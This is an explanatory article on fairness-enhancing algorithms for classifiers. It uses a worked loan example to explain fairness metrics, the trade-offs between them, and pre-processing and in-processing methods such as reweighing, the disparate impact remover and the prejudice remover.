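# Fairness-enhancing algorithms for classifiers, and how to verify that their effects hold beyond the training sample

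## What is a fairness-enhancing algorithm, and what does it try to fix?

A fairness-enhancing algorithm is a procedure that reduces differences in how a classifier treats groups of people, such as races, sexes or age groups. A classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a person and returns one of a few possible answers, usually two, such as whether to approve a loan or whether to flag a defendant as high-risk. Lenders, courts and employers use such rules, and research on making them fairer grew quickly in the late 2010s. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications on the subject, and the yearly count rose from 20 in 2017 to 46 in 2018.

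The recorded facts are the classifier's features. The label is the true answer. For a loan, it is 1 (positive) if the applicant would repay and 0 (negative) if not. Software learns the rule from a training sample, a finite set of past records with their labels. The rule usually computes a risk score, which estimates a person's chance of a positive label, and then applies a threshold to turn the score into a decision. In lending, a high risk score therefore means that the applicant is likely to repay. The sensitive attribute is the characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups being compared.

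### A lender and 1,000 applicants

Take a lender with 1,000 loan applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. Given a loan, 360 people in group A would repay and 160 in group B. The lender's classifier approves 288 of A's 360 repayers and 72 of its 240 defaulters. In group B it approves 96 of the 160 repayers and 48 of the 240 defaulters. (A real lender never finds out what the people it refused would have done. The example grants it that knowledge.)

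A person in group B who would repay has a 40% chance of being refused, compared with 20% in group A. Comparing accuracy alone would largely miss this gap, since the classifier is right about 76% of group A and 72% of group B.

The lender may never have recorded anyone's group, but other features in its data can still reveal it. For the same reason, removing the sensitive attribute from the data, a policy called fairness through unawareness, seldom works. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time of writing were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such feature is weak evidence of gender, but a browsing history contains many, and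 together they can identify gender fairly well.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Training for accuracy keeps any pattern that helps to separate repayers from defaulters. In the example, 60% of group A would repay but only 40% of group B, so group membership helps to predict repayment, and a score may well be more accurate if it can reconstruct membership from postcode, employer and spending habits. Training can therefore produce nearly the same score even if the group column is deleted. Group B also supplies fewer records, and where the link between features and repayment differs between the groups, a model trained on the pooled records will tend to fit the larger group better. Past discrimination can also affect the records. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a credit model might maximise overall profit while refusing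 creditworthy minority applicants, because its data encode past redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods.

How much the other features reveal about the sensitive attribute varies from dataset to dataset. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, and found that this variation helped predict every method's effect on differences in error rates. Deleting the attribute can also do harm. For example, the choice of some medication legitimately depends on race where race correlates with an underlying cause. Without the attribute, nobody can compute any of the figures below.

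### Measuring the difference

Y is the label, Ŷ is the decision (1 means approval) and G is the group. Each metric is a conditional probability over these variables, calculated on the lender's data by dividing one count by another.

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | P(Y = 1 given G) | 360/600 = 0.60 | 160/400 = 0.40 |
| Selection rate | P(Ŷ = 1 given G) | 360/600 = 0.60 | 144/400 = 0.36 |
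| True positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1 and G) | 288/360 = 0.80 | 96/160 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0 and G) | 72/240 = 0.30 | 48/240 = 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1 and G) | 288/360 = 0.80 | 96/144 = 0.67 |

(Group A has 360 approvals and 360 repayers by coincidence. They are not all the same people.)

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates, 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24. The disparate impact ratio divides the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's, 0.36/0.60 = 0.6. American discussions of disparate impact often use a minimum ratio of 0.8, called the 80 percent rule, and the lender's ratio is well below it.

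A lender can have a gap of zero and still lend terribly. Suppose the lender leaves group A alone and picks 240 of group B's 400 applicants by lottery. Both selection rates are now 0.60. On average, the lottery approves 96 repayers from group B, the same number as before, but 144 defaulters instead of 48. Three in five of group B's borrowers would default, which would make group B look like a bad risk in the lender's records. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection and add that a lender can select this carelessly without malice, because it has too little data on one group. They also point out that demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier, which here would approve every repayer and nobody else, giving selection rates of 0.60 for group A and 0.40 for group B.

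Their alternative is equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0. The lender's true positive rates differ by 0.2 between the groups, and its false positive rates by 0.1. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. A perfect classifier satisfies both criteria. The main objection to equalized odds is that when base rates differ, the most accurate classifier will generally have unequal error rates, so enforcing equality means doing worse for some group than the data allow. Equalized odds also depends heavily on the label. If the label reflects past injustice, equal error rates against it do little good, although *Classification* notes that this is a problem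 for any use of supervised learning.

Other criteria compare outcomes among people who received the same decision or score. Predictive parity requires that approved applicants repay equally often in both groups; the lender's figures are 0.80 and 0.67. Calibration within groups applies the same idea to scores, so 70% of people with a score of 0.7 should repay in each group. Ordinary training for accuracy often achieves approximate calibration within groups without a constraint, as long as the model can detect group membership, so adding the constraint may change very little.

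### Why every method has to pick a target

These criteria conflict, and the best-known example is the public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its positive label is reoffending, so here a false positive harms the defendant. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity. ProPublica's own tables roughly support this, since 63% of Black defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with such a score.

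Both findings can be true at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with one line of algebra. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for its positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For the lender's group A this is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.3, and for group B it is 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. If both groups had a predictive value of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.8, group A's false positive rate would stay at 0.3, but group B's would be 0.13. The lender cannot choose p, so to equalize the false positive rates it would have to let the predictive values or the true positive rates differ. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so any threshold with predictive parity had to produce some imbalance in the error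 rates.

Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict in a similar way. A group's selection rate equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If group B had group A's TPR of 0.8 and FPR of 0.3, its selection rate would be 0.50, still 0.10 below group A's. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier is no better than the lottery.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require that repayers have the same average score in both groups and that defaulters do too. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. They can approximately hold only if one of those two cases approximately holds. The proof covers any way of producing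 the scores, including human judgment.

More recently, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) quantified the conflict in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. They show that, for a score calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and imbalance between them equals the score's mean squared error times the difference between a group's share of the positive class and its share of the negative class. They call this fixed product the total unfairness budget.

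The lender's decisions can serve as a crude score of 0.76 for approved applicants and 0.27 for refused ones, the shares of each who would repay. The mean squared error of this score is 0.190. Group A makes up 69% of repayers and 50% of defaulters, a difference of 0.192 before rounding. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a total unfairness of about 0.037, of which 0.017 is imbalance and 0.020 is miscalibration. A fairness method that leaves the error unchanged can only move unfairness from one form to the other, while a more accurate score shrinks the total. But the terms carry signs, so unfairness in opposite directions can cancel, and the sum does not include demographic parity.

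So a method has to aim at some criterion and tolerate violations of others, and in lending the choice affects who gets a loan. *Classification* compares lending rules on Federal Reserve data covering 174,047 people, assuming that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. Thresholds that maximised profit gave the Asian group twice the true positive rate of the Black group. Thresholds that equalised acceptance rates gave the Black group more than three times the false positive rate of the Asian group. In the original analysis by Hardt and colleagues, a single threshold for everyone earned more than equalized odds, which earned more than demographic parity.

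### What a fairness figure describes

The lender's gap of 0.24 was calculated from 1,000 particular people, whereas the criteria concern probabilities in a whole population. Hardt and colleagues openly ignore this difference and treat the probabilities as known, which a lender cannot do. If the 1,000 records were used to build the classifier, 0.24 is the gap in the training sample. The gap in the population behind those records, such as everyone who might have applied to this lender that year, is not directly observed and may be larger. The classifier will then be used on people from the deployment distribution, who may be next year's applicants or those of a branch in another state, with different incomes, base rates and mix of groups.

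Much of the published evidence comes from a handful of public datasets. One of them, Adult, holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, found that this cutoff was at the 88th percentile of Black incomes and the 89th percentile of women's, so nearly nine in ten people in those groups have a negative label. Moving the cutoff changed the size of the disparities and how well fairness methods appeared to work.

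The commonly used COMPAS file covers 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with scores from 2013 and 2014. Its label is a new arrest within two years, which is not the same as a new offence. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the file includes 998 reoffenders who entered too late for a full two years of follow-up but omits non-reoffenders who entered equally late. This processing error raises the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but does not affect false positive rates.

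Ding and colleagues built the software package folktables to replace Adult. It draws five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, on income, public health insurance, moving house, employment and commuting time. The income task has 1,664,500 records for 2018. The data cover every state and each year from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can train a classifier on one population and test it on another. Researchers still use the older datasets. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) runs its comparison on Adult, COMPAS and the census income task, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds Adult and COMPAS to its 120 census tasks.

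### Where a method can intervene

A fairness method can act before training (pre-processing), during it (in-processing) or after it (post-processing). Of the 341 publications in the survey by Hort and colleagues, 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, and 70 used more than one.

In post-processing, the lender keeps its trained model and changes how scores become decisions, for instance by setting a lower threshold for group B. This works with any score, including one from an outside vendor. The common objection is that two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group.

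In-processing changes the training so that the software looks for a rule that is accurate and has a small gap. It can reach the best combination of the two, but the lender needs access to the raw data and the training code, and a given technique typically works with only certain kinds of model.

Pre-processing changes only the training data. The lender might change some of the labels, or transform the features so that they reveal less about group membership. If the transformed features carried no information about group membership, any classifier that used only those features would satisfy demographic parity in that population.

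## How do pre-processing methods change the training data?

Reweighing, the mildest pre-processing method, leaves every record unchanged and adjusts only how much each one counts in training. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) describe it alongside two related methods, one that changes labels and one that duplicates and drops records. All three are meant to produce a training sample in which the label is independent of the group, so that knowing an applicant's group doesn't help predict whether they would repay. The lender's records are far from meeting this condition, since the two groups have base rates of 60% and 40%.

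### Reweighing

Each record gets a weight that depends only on its group a and its label y:

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

A record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and label if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually has it. Group A makes up 60% of the lender's 1,000 applicants, and 520 of all applicants are repayers. If group and label were independent, group A's repayers would make up 0.6 × 0.52 = 31.2% of all records. They actually make up 36%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.312/0.36 = 0.867.

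| Group and label | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 360 | 0.867 | 312 |
| A, would default | 240 | 1.2 | 288 |
| B, would repay | 160 | 1.3 | 208 |
| B, would default | 240 | 0.8 | 192 |

The weighted base rate is 312/600 = 52% in group A and 208/400 = 52% in group B. Both groups keep their size, and the overall share of repayers stays at 52%. During training, the software multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the record's weight. In group B, wrongly refusing a repayer adds a penalty of 1.3 units and wrongly approving a defaulter adds 0.8, which pushes the classifier towards approving more of that group. In group A, the weights push it towards approving fewer people.

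Reweighing guarantees equal base rates across groups in the weighted training sample. Kamiran and Calders claim only that a classifier trained on such data is "likely" to discriminate less. The documentation of AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods, likewise describes the aim as fairness "before classification".

### Resampling and relabelling

Reweighing works with any model, but *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on fairness methods, notes that the training software must be able to use the weights. If it can't, the lender can resample instead, drawing 312 records from group A's 360 repayers, 288 from A's 240 defaulters, 208 from B's 160 repayers and 192 from B's 240 defaulters, so that some records are left out and others appear twice. Uniform sampling chooses these records at random. Preferential sampling trains a preliminary model to score everyone,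 then duplicates or drops the records nearest the boundary between approval and refusal, on the theory that discrimination is most likely to have affected borderline cases.

Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, is more intrusive. The lender uses the preliminary model to rank group B's defaulters and group A's repayers, then changes the highest-scoring B defaulters to repayers and the same number of the lowest-scoring A repayers to defaulters. The number of labels changed in each group is the difference in base rates times the two group sizes, divided by the total number of people: 0.20 × 600 × 400/1,000 = 48. Afterwards 312 people in group A and 208 in group B have a positive label, the same totals as under reweighing, but 96 records now have false labels (or corrected ones, if discrimination produced the old labels).

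That count also measures the accuracy lost by achieving parity. A classifier that predicted the original labels perfectly would have to get 96 of 1,000 decisions wrong to equalise its selection rates without changing the total number of loans, a loss of 9.6 points of accuracy. If the lender could make more loans, it could equalise the rates by approving 80 of group B's defaulters, a loss of 8 points. Kamiran and Calders prove that these are the smallest possible losses for a perfect classifier, and that they grow in proportion to the gap removed. An ordinary classifier with scores can lose less accuracy, because the first decisions to be changed are those with scores closest to the cutoff.

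Their experiments applied pre-processing only to the training records and measured the results on other, unmodified records. On the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, an ordinary decision tree had a demographic parity gap of 16.5 percentage points and an accuracy of 86.1%. Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.3 points and the accuracy to 84.3%. It also reduced the gap from 17.9 points to 0.1 for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each record the majority label of the seven most similar training records.

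The same cleaning left different gaps depending on the learner. Unstable learners, whose output changes a lot when the data change a little, reflected more of the correction in their predictions. One series of experiments used massaged data and varied the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier from 1 to 19. As the number rose and the classifier became more stable, its accuracy and its gap increased.

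### Why fair data can still give unfair decisions

Suppose the lender trains the classifier on one feature, whether the applicant has a steady job, and the original classifier approved exactly the applicants who do: 288 repayers and 72 defaulters in group A, and 96 repayers and 48 defaulters in group B. After reweighing, applicants with steady jobs count as 374 repayers and 125 defaulters, so 75% of them repay. Those without steady jobs count as 146 repayers and 355 defaulters, so 29% repay. The most accurate rule on the reweighed data is still to approve everyone with a steady job and refuse everyone else.

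This is the classifier the lender started with, so the gaps between the groups are unchanged. It satisfies neither demographic parity nor equalized odds, although the weights worked exactly as intended. Giving the software the group column makes no difference here. Among people with steady jobs, the weighted share who repay is 74% in group A and 76% in group B, and among the rest it is 24% and 35%, so the best decision for each job status is the same in both groups.

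The weights removed the link between group and label but not between group and having a steady job. People in the same group with the same label all have the same weight, so reweighing can't change the true or false positive rate of any fixed rule. Reweighing helps only if training on the weighted data produces a different rule.

Another problem is that real applicants have no weights. Suppose training did find a rule with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.30 in both groups. On the weighted data, both selection rates would be 0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.30 = 0.56. Among actual applicants, whose base rates still differ, they would be 0.60 and 0.50, so the rule would satisfy equalized odds but not demographic parity. Neither example depends on having too few records, since the same thing would happen if the 1,000 applicants were the entire population.

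In some experiments, a decision tree became less fair after reweighing. Reweighing can also shift errors from one group to another. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) tested six classifiers on synthetic data without societal bias, repeating the experiment 3,000 times. Reweighing raised positive predictions and reduced false negatives for the group with the lower base rate, but it could also lead to underestimation for the other group. The size of these effects depended on the groups' relative sizes and base rates. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in real data, where societal bias made it hard to tell what caused the harm.

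### The disparate impact remover

In the steady-job example, the problem came through a feature. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) change the features and leave the labels unchanged. Their method, the disparate impact remover, replaces each person's feature value with one that depends only on the person's rank within their own group.

Take monthly income, and suppose that the 90th percentile is $6,000 in group A and $4,400 in group B. The method sets both to the median of the two, in practice the midpoint, $5,200. It does the same at every other rank. In symbols, if F_g(x) is the rank of value x within group g and M is the distribution made up of these medians, the repaired value is

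x′ = F_M⁻¹(F_g(x))

Applicants keep their order within each group, so the best-paid applicant in group B is still the best-paid there. Using the median also minimizes the total movement of the groups' distributions. A lender that finds full repair too drastic can move each value only part of the way. Half repair would give $5,600 and $4,800.

After full repair, the feature has the same distribution in both groups, so any classifier that uses only this feature must select both groups at the same rate. Reweighing doesn't guarantee this about a classifier's decisions. Feldman and colleagues relate the guarantee to how well someone could guess a person's group from the data. They measure this by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates on the two groups, which is 0.5 for pure chance. If a classifier breaks the 80 percent rule and selects a share β of the disadvantaged group, someone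 can guess group membership from its decisions alone with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8. For the lender, β is 0.36 and the limit is 0.455. Guessing "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone refused is wrong for 40% of group A and 36% of group B, an average of 0.38, which is within the limit. The bound also implies that if nobody can guess better than chance from the features, no classifier that uses only those features can break the rule.

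The guarantee is weaker with several features, because the method repairs each feature separately and the proof covers only the single-feature case. Suppose that in group A the people with above-median incomes also have above-median savings, while in group B they have below-median savings. Repair gives the two groups the same distribution of income and the same distribution of savings, but a rule that requires both to be above the median still selects half of group A and nobody from group B. Even with one feature, the guarantee covers selection rates, not equalized odds.

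The method also handles only features with a natural order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped the others in their experiments. Full repair by sex reduced utility, which they define as one minus the average of the error rates on positive and negative labels, from about 74% to 72% on Adult. On the German credit data, 1,000 bank customers grouped by whether they were older than 25, utility fell from about 72% to 50%, the level of random guessing. *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, describes the loss of predictive power as great for any classifier. The Adult result suggests that this is too sweeping, and that the loss depends on how much of the useful information in the features is related to the group.

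### Learned fair representations

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, go further and replace the whole record with a new description. Their software invents a small set of prototypes, which are points in the space of features and work rather like typical applicants. It describes each real applicant by a list of probabilities, one per prototype, with nearer prototypes getting higher ones:

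P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

Here x is the applicant's record, v_k is prototype k and d is a distance. Each prototype has a score w_k between 0 and 1, and an applicant's score is the average of these, weighted by the applicant's probabilities. Training chooses the prototypes and their scores to minimise

L = A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

- L_z, for parity, compares the groups' average probabilities for each prototype and adds up the absolute differences.
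- L_x, for reconstruction, is the squared error in recovering the original features from the prototypes. It stops the software from throwing everything away.
- L_y, for prediction, penalises scores that are far from the true labels.

The user chooses the three A's, which weight the aims. Parity conflicts with the other aims, so in practice L_z ends up small rather than zero. On Adult's test records, the average probabilities for men and women differed by at most 0.0027 for any prototype.

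If L_z is exactly zero, both groups have the same average score, whatever scores the prototypes have. This doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, because a lender usually applies a threshold. For example, with two prototypes that have scores of 1 and 0, everyone in group A might have a probability of 0.6 for the high-scoring prototype, while half of group B has 0.8 and the other half 0.4. Both groups average 0.6 and L_z is zero, but a threshold of 0.5 approves all of group A and half of group B. To get equal selection rates from equal averages, the lender would have to approve each person at random with a probability equal to their score, or randomly draw one prototype per person using their probabilities and decide from that alone.

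Zemel and colleagues intended an impartial party to build the representation and vendors to train whatever they liked on it. To test this, they took a representation built for predicting income on the Adult dataset and used it to predict age. Compared with a linear model trained on the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap between the sexes fell by more than 97%. Alves, Bernier and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions*, class the method as a hybrid of several kinds of intervention because it trains a predictor along with the representation.

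Whether a representation can make every later classifier fair depends on whether its designer has access to the distribution on which fairness is judged. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* proves that the mutual information between the representation and the group, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, limits the demographic parity gap of any decision procedure that uses the representation. But this mutual information is specific to a particular population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier in every population. Intuitively, if a representation describes some member of group A differently from some member of group B, a classifier can separate the groups in a population where nearly everyone resembles those two people. The positive results avoid this problem because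 their designers have access to the relevant distribution.

Equalized odds is even harder to guarantee because it depends on the label. The same work proves that one representation can't allow accurate classifiers for two substantially different tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for every classifier on both. Even for a single task, *Fair Representation* (2021) derives a trade-off between how fair a representation is and how well it separates positive from negative cases. In the lender's case, the trade-off arises because, when repayment rates differ between groups, a description that revealed exactly who would repay would also reveal something about group membership.

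### Optimized pre-processing

A lender might also want a limit on how far the method can alter any one person's record. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, build in such a limit. Their software looks for a randomised rule that turns a person's features X and label Y into new ones, X′ and Y′, with probabilities that depend on X, Y and the group G. It keeps the overall distribution of (X′, Y′) as close as possible to that of (X, Y), subject to two constraints:

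- Discrimination: |P(Y′ = y | G = g) / P_T(y) − 1| ≤ ε, for every group g and both labels y, where P_T is a target distribution of labels.
- Individual distortion: for every combination of group, features and label, the expected size of the change, on a scale the user defines, must stay below a limit c.

With the lender's overall base rate of 52% as the target and ε = 0.05, each group's transformed base rate must lie between 49.6% and 54.4%. Without the distortion constraint, the method could replace every applicant with a random draw from the whole population. This would preserve the overall distribution and make the groups match exactly, but it would be absurd because each applicant's new record would be unrelated to the old one.

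Calmon and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 COMPAS records, with race and sex together as the sensitive attribute. They set a prohibitive penalty on changing anyone's label from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended", and small penalties for changes such as moving to the next age category. The transformation lowered the reoffending rate in the data from 59.3% to 40.4% for Black men and from 43.0% to 40.4% for white men. The rates for Black and white women stayed at 39.3% and 36.7%. For young Black men who had reoffended, the label changed most often, followed by the age category. The constraints can also be incompatible. Under a tighter distortion limit, the software found no solution once ε fell to about 0.2.

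The discrimination constraint applies to the transformed labels. It carries over to the model's decisions if the model reproduces the probabilities of Y′ given X′ and the group, and if new applicants' data is transformed too. A model with a 50% threshold, for example, doesn't reproduce these probabilities, because if 52% of the people with certain features have a positive transformed label, it approves all of them. The constraint also generally doesn't carry over if the model isn't given the group, unless X′ already contains all the information the group provides about Y′. The software can impose this as an extra condition, but the problem then becomes non-convex, so a standard solver may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

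Calmon and colleagues also bound the error from estimating the population with n records. With high probability, the discrimination limit that holds for the population is higher than the one set on the sample by an amount that shrinks roughly like √(log n / n), though the bound is loose if some combination of group and label is very rare. *Optimized preprocessing for discrimination prevention*, the conference version, adds tests with logistic regression and random forests, which average many decision trees. Accuracy fell in these tests, and discrimination on test records was close to the target but didn't match it, partly because the classifiers only approximated the transformed labels.

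### What a lender needs, and what it gives up

Pre-processing is attractive in practice because the lender can keep using whatever training software it likes. One team can clean the data and others can train on it, or an agency can publish a cleaned dataset without knowing what people will build from it.

Reweighing, resampling and massaging use the group label only during training, so the classifier can be used on applicants whose group is not recorded. Kamiran and Calders consider this a requirement, because a lender might have to defend in court a decision that used the group directly. The disparate impact remover, by contrast, needs a new applicant's group to select which group's ranking to use. Optimized pre-processing also needs the group, as does the version of learned fair representations that measures distance differently in each group. Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that using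 the group in a model may count as disparate treatment, the American legal term for explicitly treating people differently because of their group.

All of these methods need the original training records with group labels, so a lender that buys its scores from a vendor can't use them. Several also alter the records. After massaging, the training file lists 48 people who would have repaid as defaulters, and a model trained on it may be hard to explain to one of them. Reweighing avoids this because it leaves the original entries intact and anyone can inspect the four weights.

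Most of the methods lower accuracy as measured against the original labels. Feldman and colleagues note that if the earlier accuracy came from reproducing discriminatory decisions, losing some of it may be the goal. This argument is stronger when the label records a past human judgment, such as who got hired, than when it records whether someone repaid a loan.

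## How do in-processing methods build fairness into training?

Reweighing left the lender's steady-job classifier unchanged. In-processing methods penalize a classifier during training for a large gap between the groups, even if the classifier is accurate.

Ordinary training looks for the classifier with the smallest average error on the training sample. If θ stands for the classifier's adjustable numbers, such as the weight it gives to income, and ℓ is the loss for one prediction, training minimises

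L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(prediction for person i, label of person i)

The lender can add a penalty and minimise L(θ) + η × U(θ), where U measures unfairness and η sets the penalty's weight. Or it can add a constraint and minimise L(θ) subject to U(θ) ≤ c. The lender chooses η or c before training, and learns only afterwards how large a gap remains under the penalty or how much accuracy was lost to the constraint. The two methods are closely related, since solving a constrained problem usually means finding the η at which the penalised version just meets the limit.

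Most training software can't use the demographic parity gap itself as U, though it is the obvious choice. The software changes θ in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the objective. A selection rate is one count divided by another, so it stays the same until a step moves an applicant across the threshold, and then it jumps. This leaves the gap without a slope to show which direction would reduce it. Most in-processing methods therefore replace the gap with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate or relaxation. Reducing the surrogate doesn't always reduce the real gap.

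### The prejudice remover

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, penalise the mutual information between the prediction and the group:

I = Σ P(ŷ, g) × ln[P(ŷ, g) / (P(ŷ) × P(g))]

The sum runs over both predictions and both groups. It is zero when the prediction gives no information about the group. It is 0.028 for the lender's original decisions, and would be 0.673 if everyone's group could be inferred perfectly from the decisions. The software adds η times this penalty, summed over the records, to the ordinary loss of a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.

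The method computes the penalty from the model's probabilities rather than its yes-or-no decisions to keep the penalty smooth. The "selection rate" in the formula is therefore a group's average probability. The penalty is zero when these averages match, but, as with learned fair representations, applying a threshold can still produce unequal selection rates.

Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on 16,281 records from the Adult dataset, using sex as the sensitive attribute, and averaged the results over five held-out portions of the data.

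| Penalty weight η | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 85.1% | 18.9 points |
| 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 points |
| 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 points |
| 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 point |

The last row is less impressive than it looks. Roughly 24% of these people had a high income, so a model that predicted "low" for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. At η = 30 the predictions had lost most of their information about income, and the ratio of their information about sex to their information about income was nearly twice that of the unpenalised model's predictions. This ratio was lowest, and therefore best, at η = 15.

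The method doesn't guarantee any particular gap on the training sample. A larger η pushes towards less mutual information, but the penalty is not convex, so the software may miss the best solution. Results on artificial data became unstable once η passed 200. The method also fits separate weights for each group, so the lender would need to know a new applicant's group. Monnier, George and colleagues extend the same idea in *MIFair* to several sensitive attributes at once and to more than two possible answers.

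### A constraint on covariance

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted a problem that standard software could solve to its true optimum. Their stand-in uses each applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary, d(x), which is positive for people the classifier approves, negative for people it refuses, and larger in size the further they are from the cutoff. Training minimises the loss subject to

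|(1/n) × Σ (z_i − z̄) × d(x_i)| ≤ c

Here z is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and z̄ is its average, 0.6 for the lender. The left-hand side is the absolute value of the covariance between group and distance. With two groups, it equals the product of the group shares (0.24 for the lender) times the absolute difference between the groups' average distances. For a linear classifier, the distance is a weighted sum of the features, so the problem stays convex and training can't get stuck at an inferior solution. Group membership appears only in the constraint, so the finished classifier doesn't need it.

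Zafar and colleagues also reverse the problem, minimising the covariance while limiting how much the classifier's loss may increase. They had in mind the "business necessity" clause in American disparate impact law, which lets an employer justify some disparity by performance needs. A finer version ensures that chosen people approved by the original classifier stay approved. On a dataset of 41,188 bank clients, the ordinary constraint had raised the disparate impact ratio only by taking positive decisions away from the favoured group, which a bank might dislike. The finer version gave more positive decisions to both groups, but was less accurate at the same ratio.

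In the experiments, tighter limits on the covariance were associated with higher disparate impact ratios. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed this link but did not derive it. The method guarantees only that the covariance on the training sample is at most c.

### When the constraint holds and the gap remains

The lender's selection rates can differ even when the covariance is zero. Suppose that everyone approved in group A is at distance 1 and everyone refused is at −1, so the group's average is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.2. In group B, everyone refused is also at −1, but everyone approved is at 2.33, so the average is 0.36 × 2.33 − 0.64 = 0.2. Because the averages are equal, the covariance is zero and the classifier satisfies even the strictest version of the constraint, although it approves 60% of group A and 36% of group B.

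Now suppose the lender gets more cautious and lowers everyone's distance by 1.5. Both averages fall by the same amount, so the covariance stays at zero and the constraint is still met. But the classifier now refuses everyone in group A and still approves 36% of group B, so the gap has gone from 24 points in A's favour to 36 points in B's favour.

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that linear stand-ins in general have this flaw, because they ignore the intercept, the constant that shifts the whole boundary. The problem is worse with flexible models, which can satisfy the constraint by moving a few people very far from the boundary. This changes the averages a lot but barely changes the selection rates. In a test on 1,000 Adult training records, tightening the fairness limit did not affect the gap when the model was complex. It worked only when a separate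 setting, meant to prevent overfitting, kept the model simple.

Distant points are common in real data. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, counted 7.6% of Adult test records and 5.1% of COMPAS test records as unusually far from the boundary, nearly all on the positive side. They replace the raw distance with a steep S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so no single person can count for more than 1. If every person's value on the curve is within γ of the 0 or 1 it represents, each group's average is off by at most γ, and the gap between groups by at most 2γ. But most people are near the boundary, where the curve has to be very steep to get close to 0 or 1. A very steep curve is almost flat everywhere else, which brings back the original problem of having no slope to follow. Even so, in tests on three datasets, a moderately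 steep curve gave smaller and steadier gaps than stand-ins with no upper limit.

Another approach limits the fairness gap by constraining two approximations of it, one that bounds it from above and one from below. Lohaus and colleagues found that, on their illustrative data, no classifier could satisfy both constraints even when the limit was 1.13, although the gap itself can never exceed 1.

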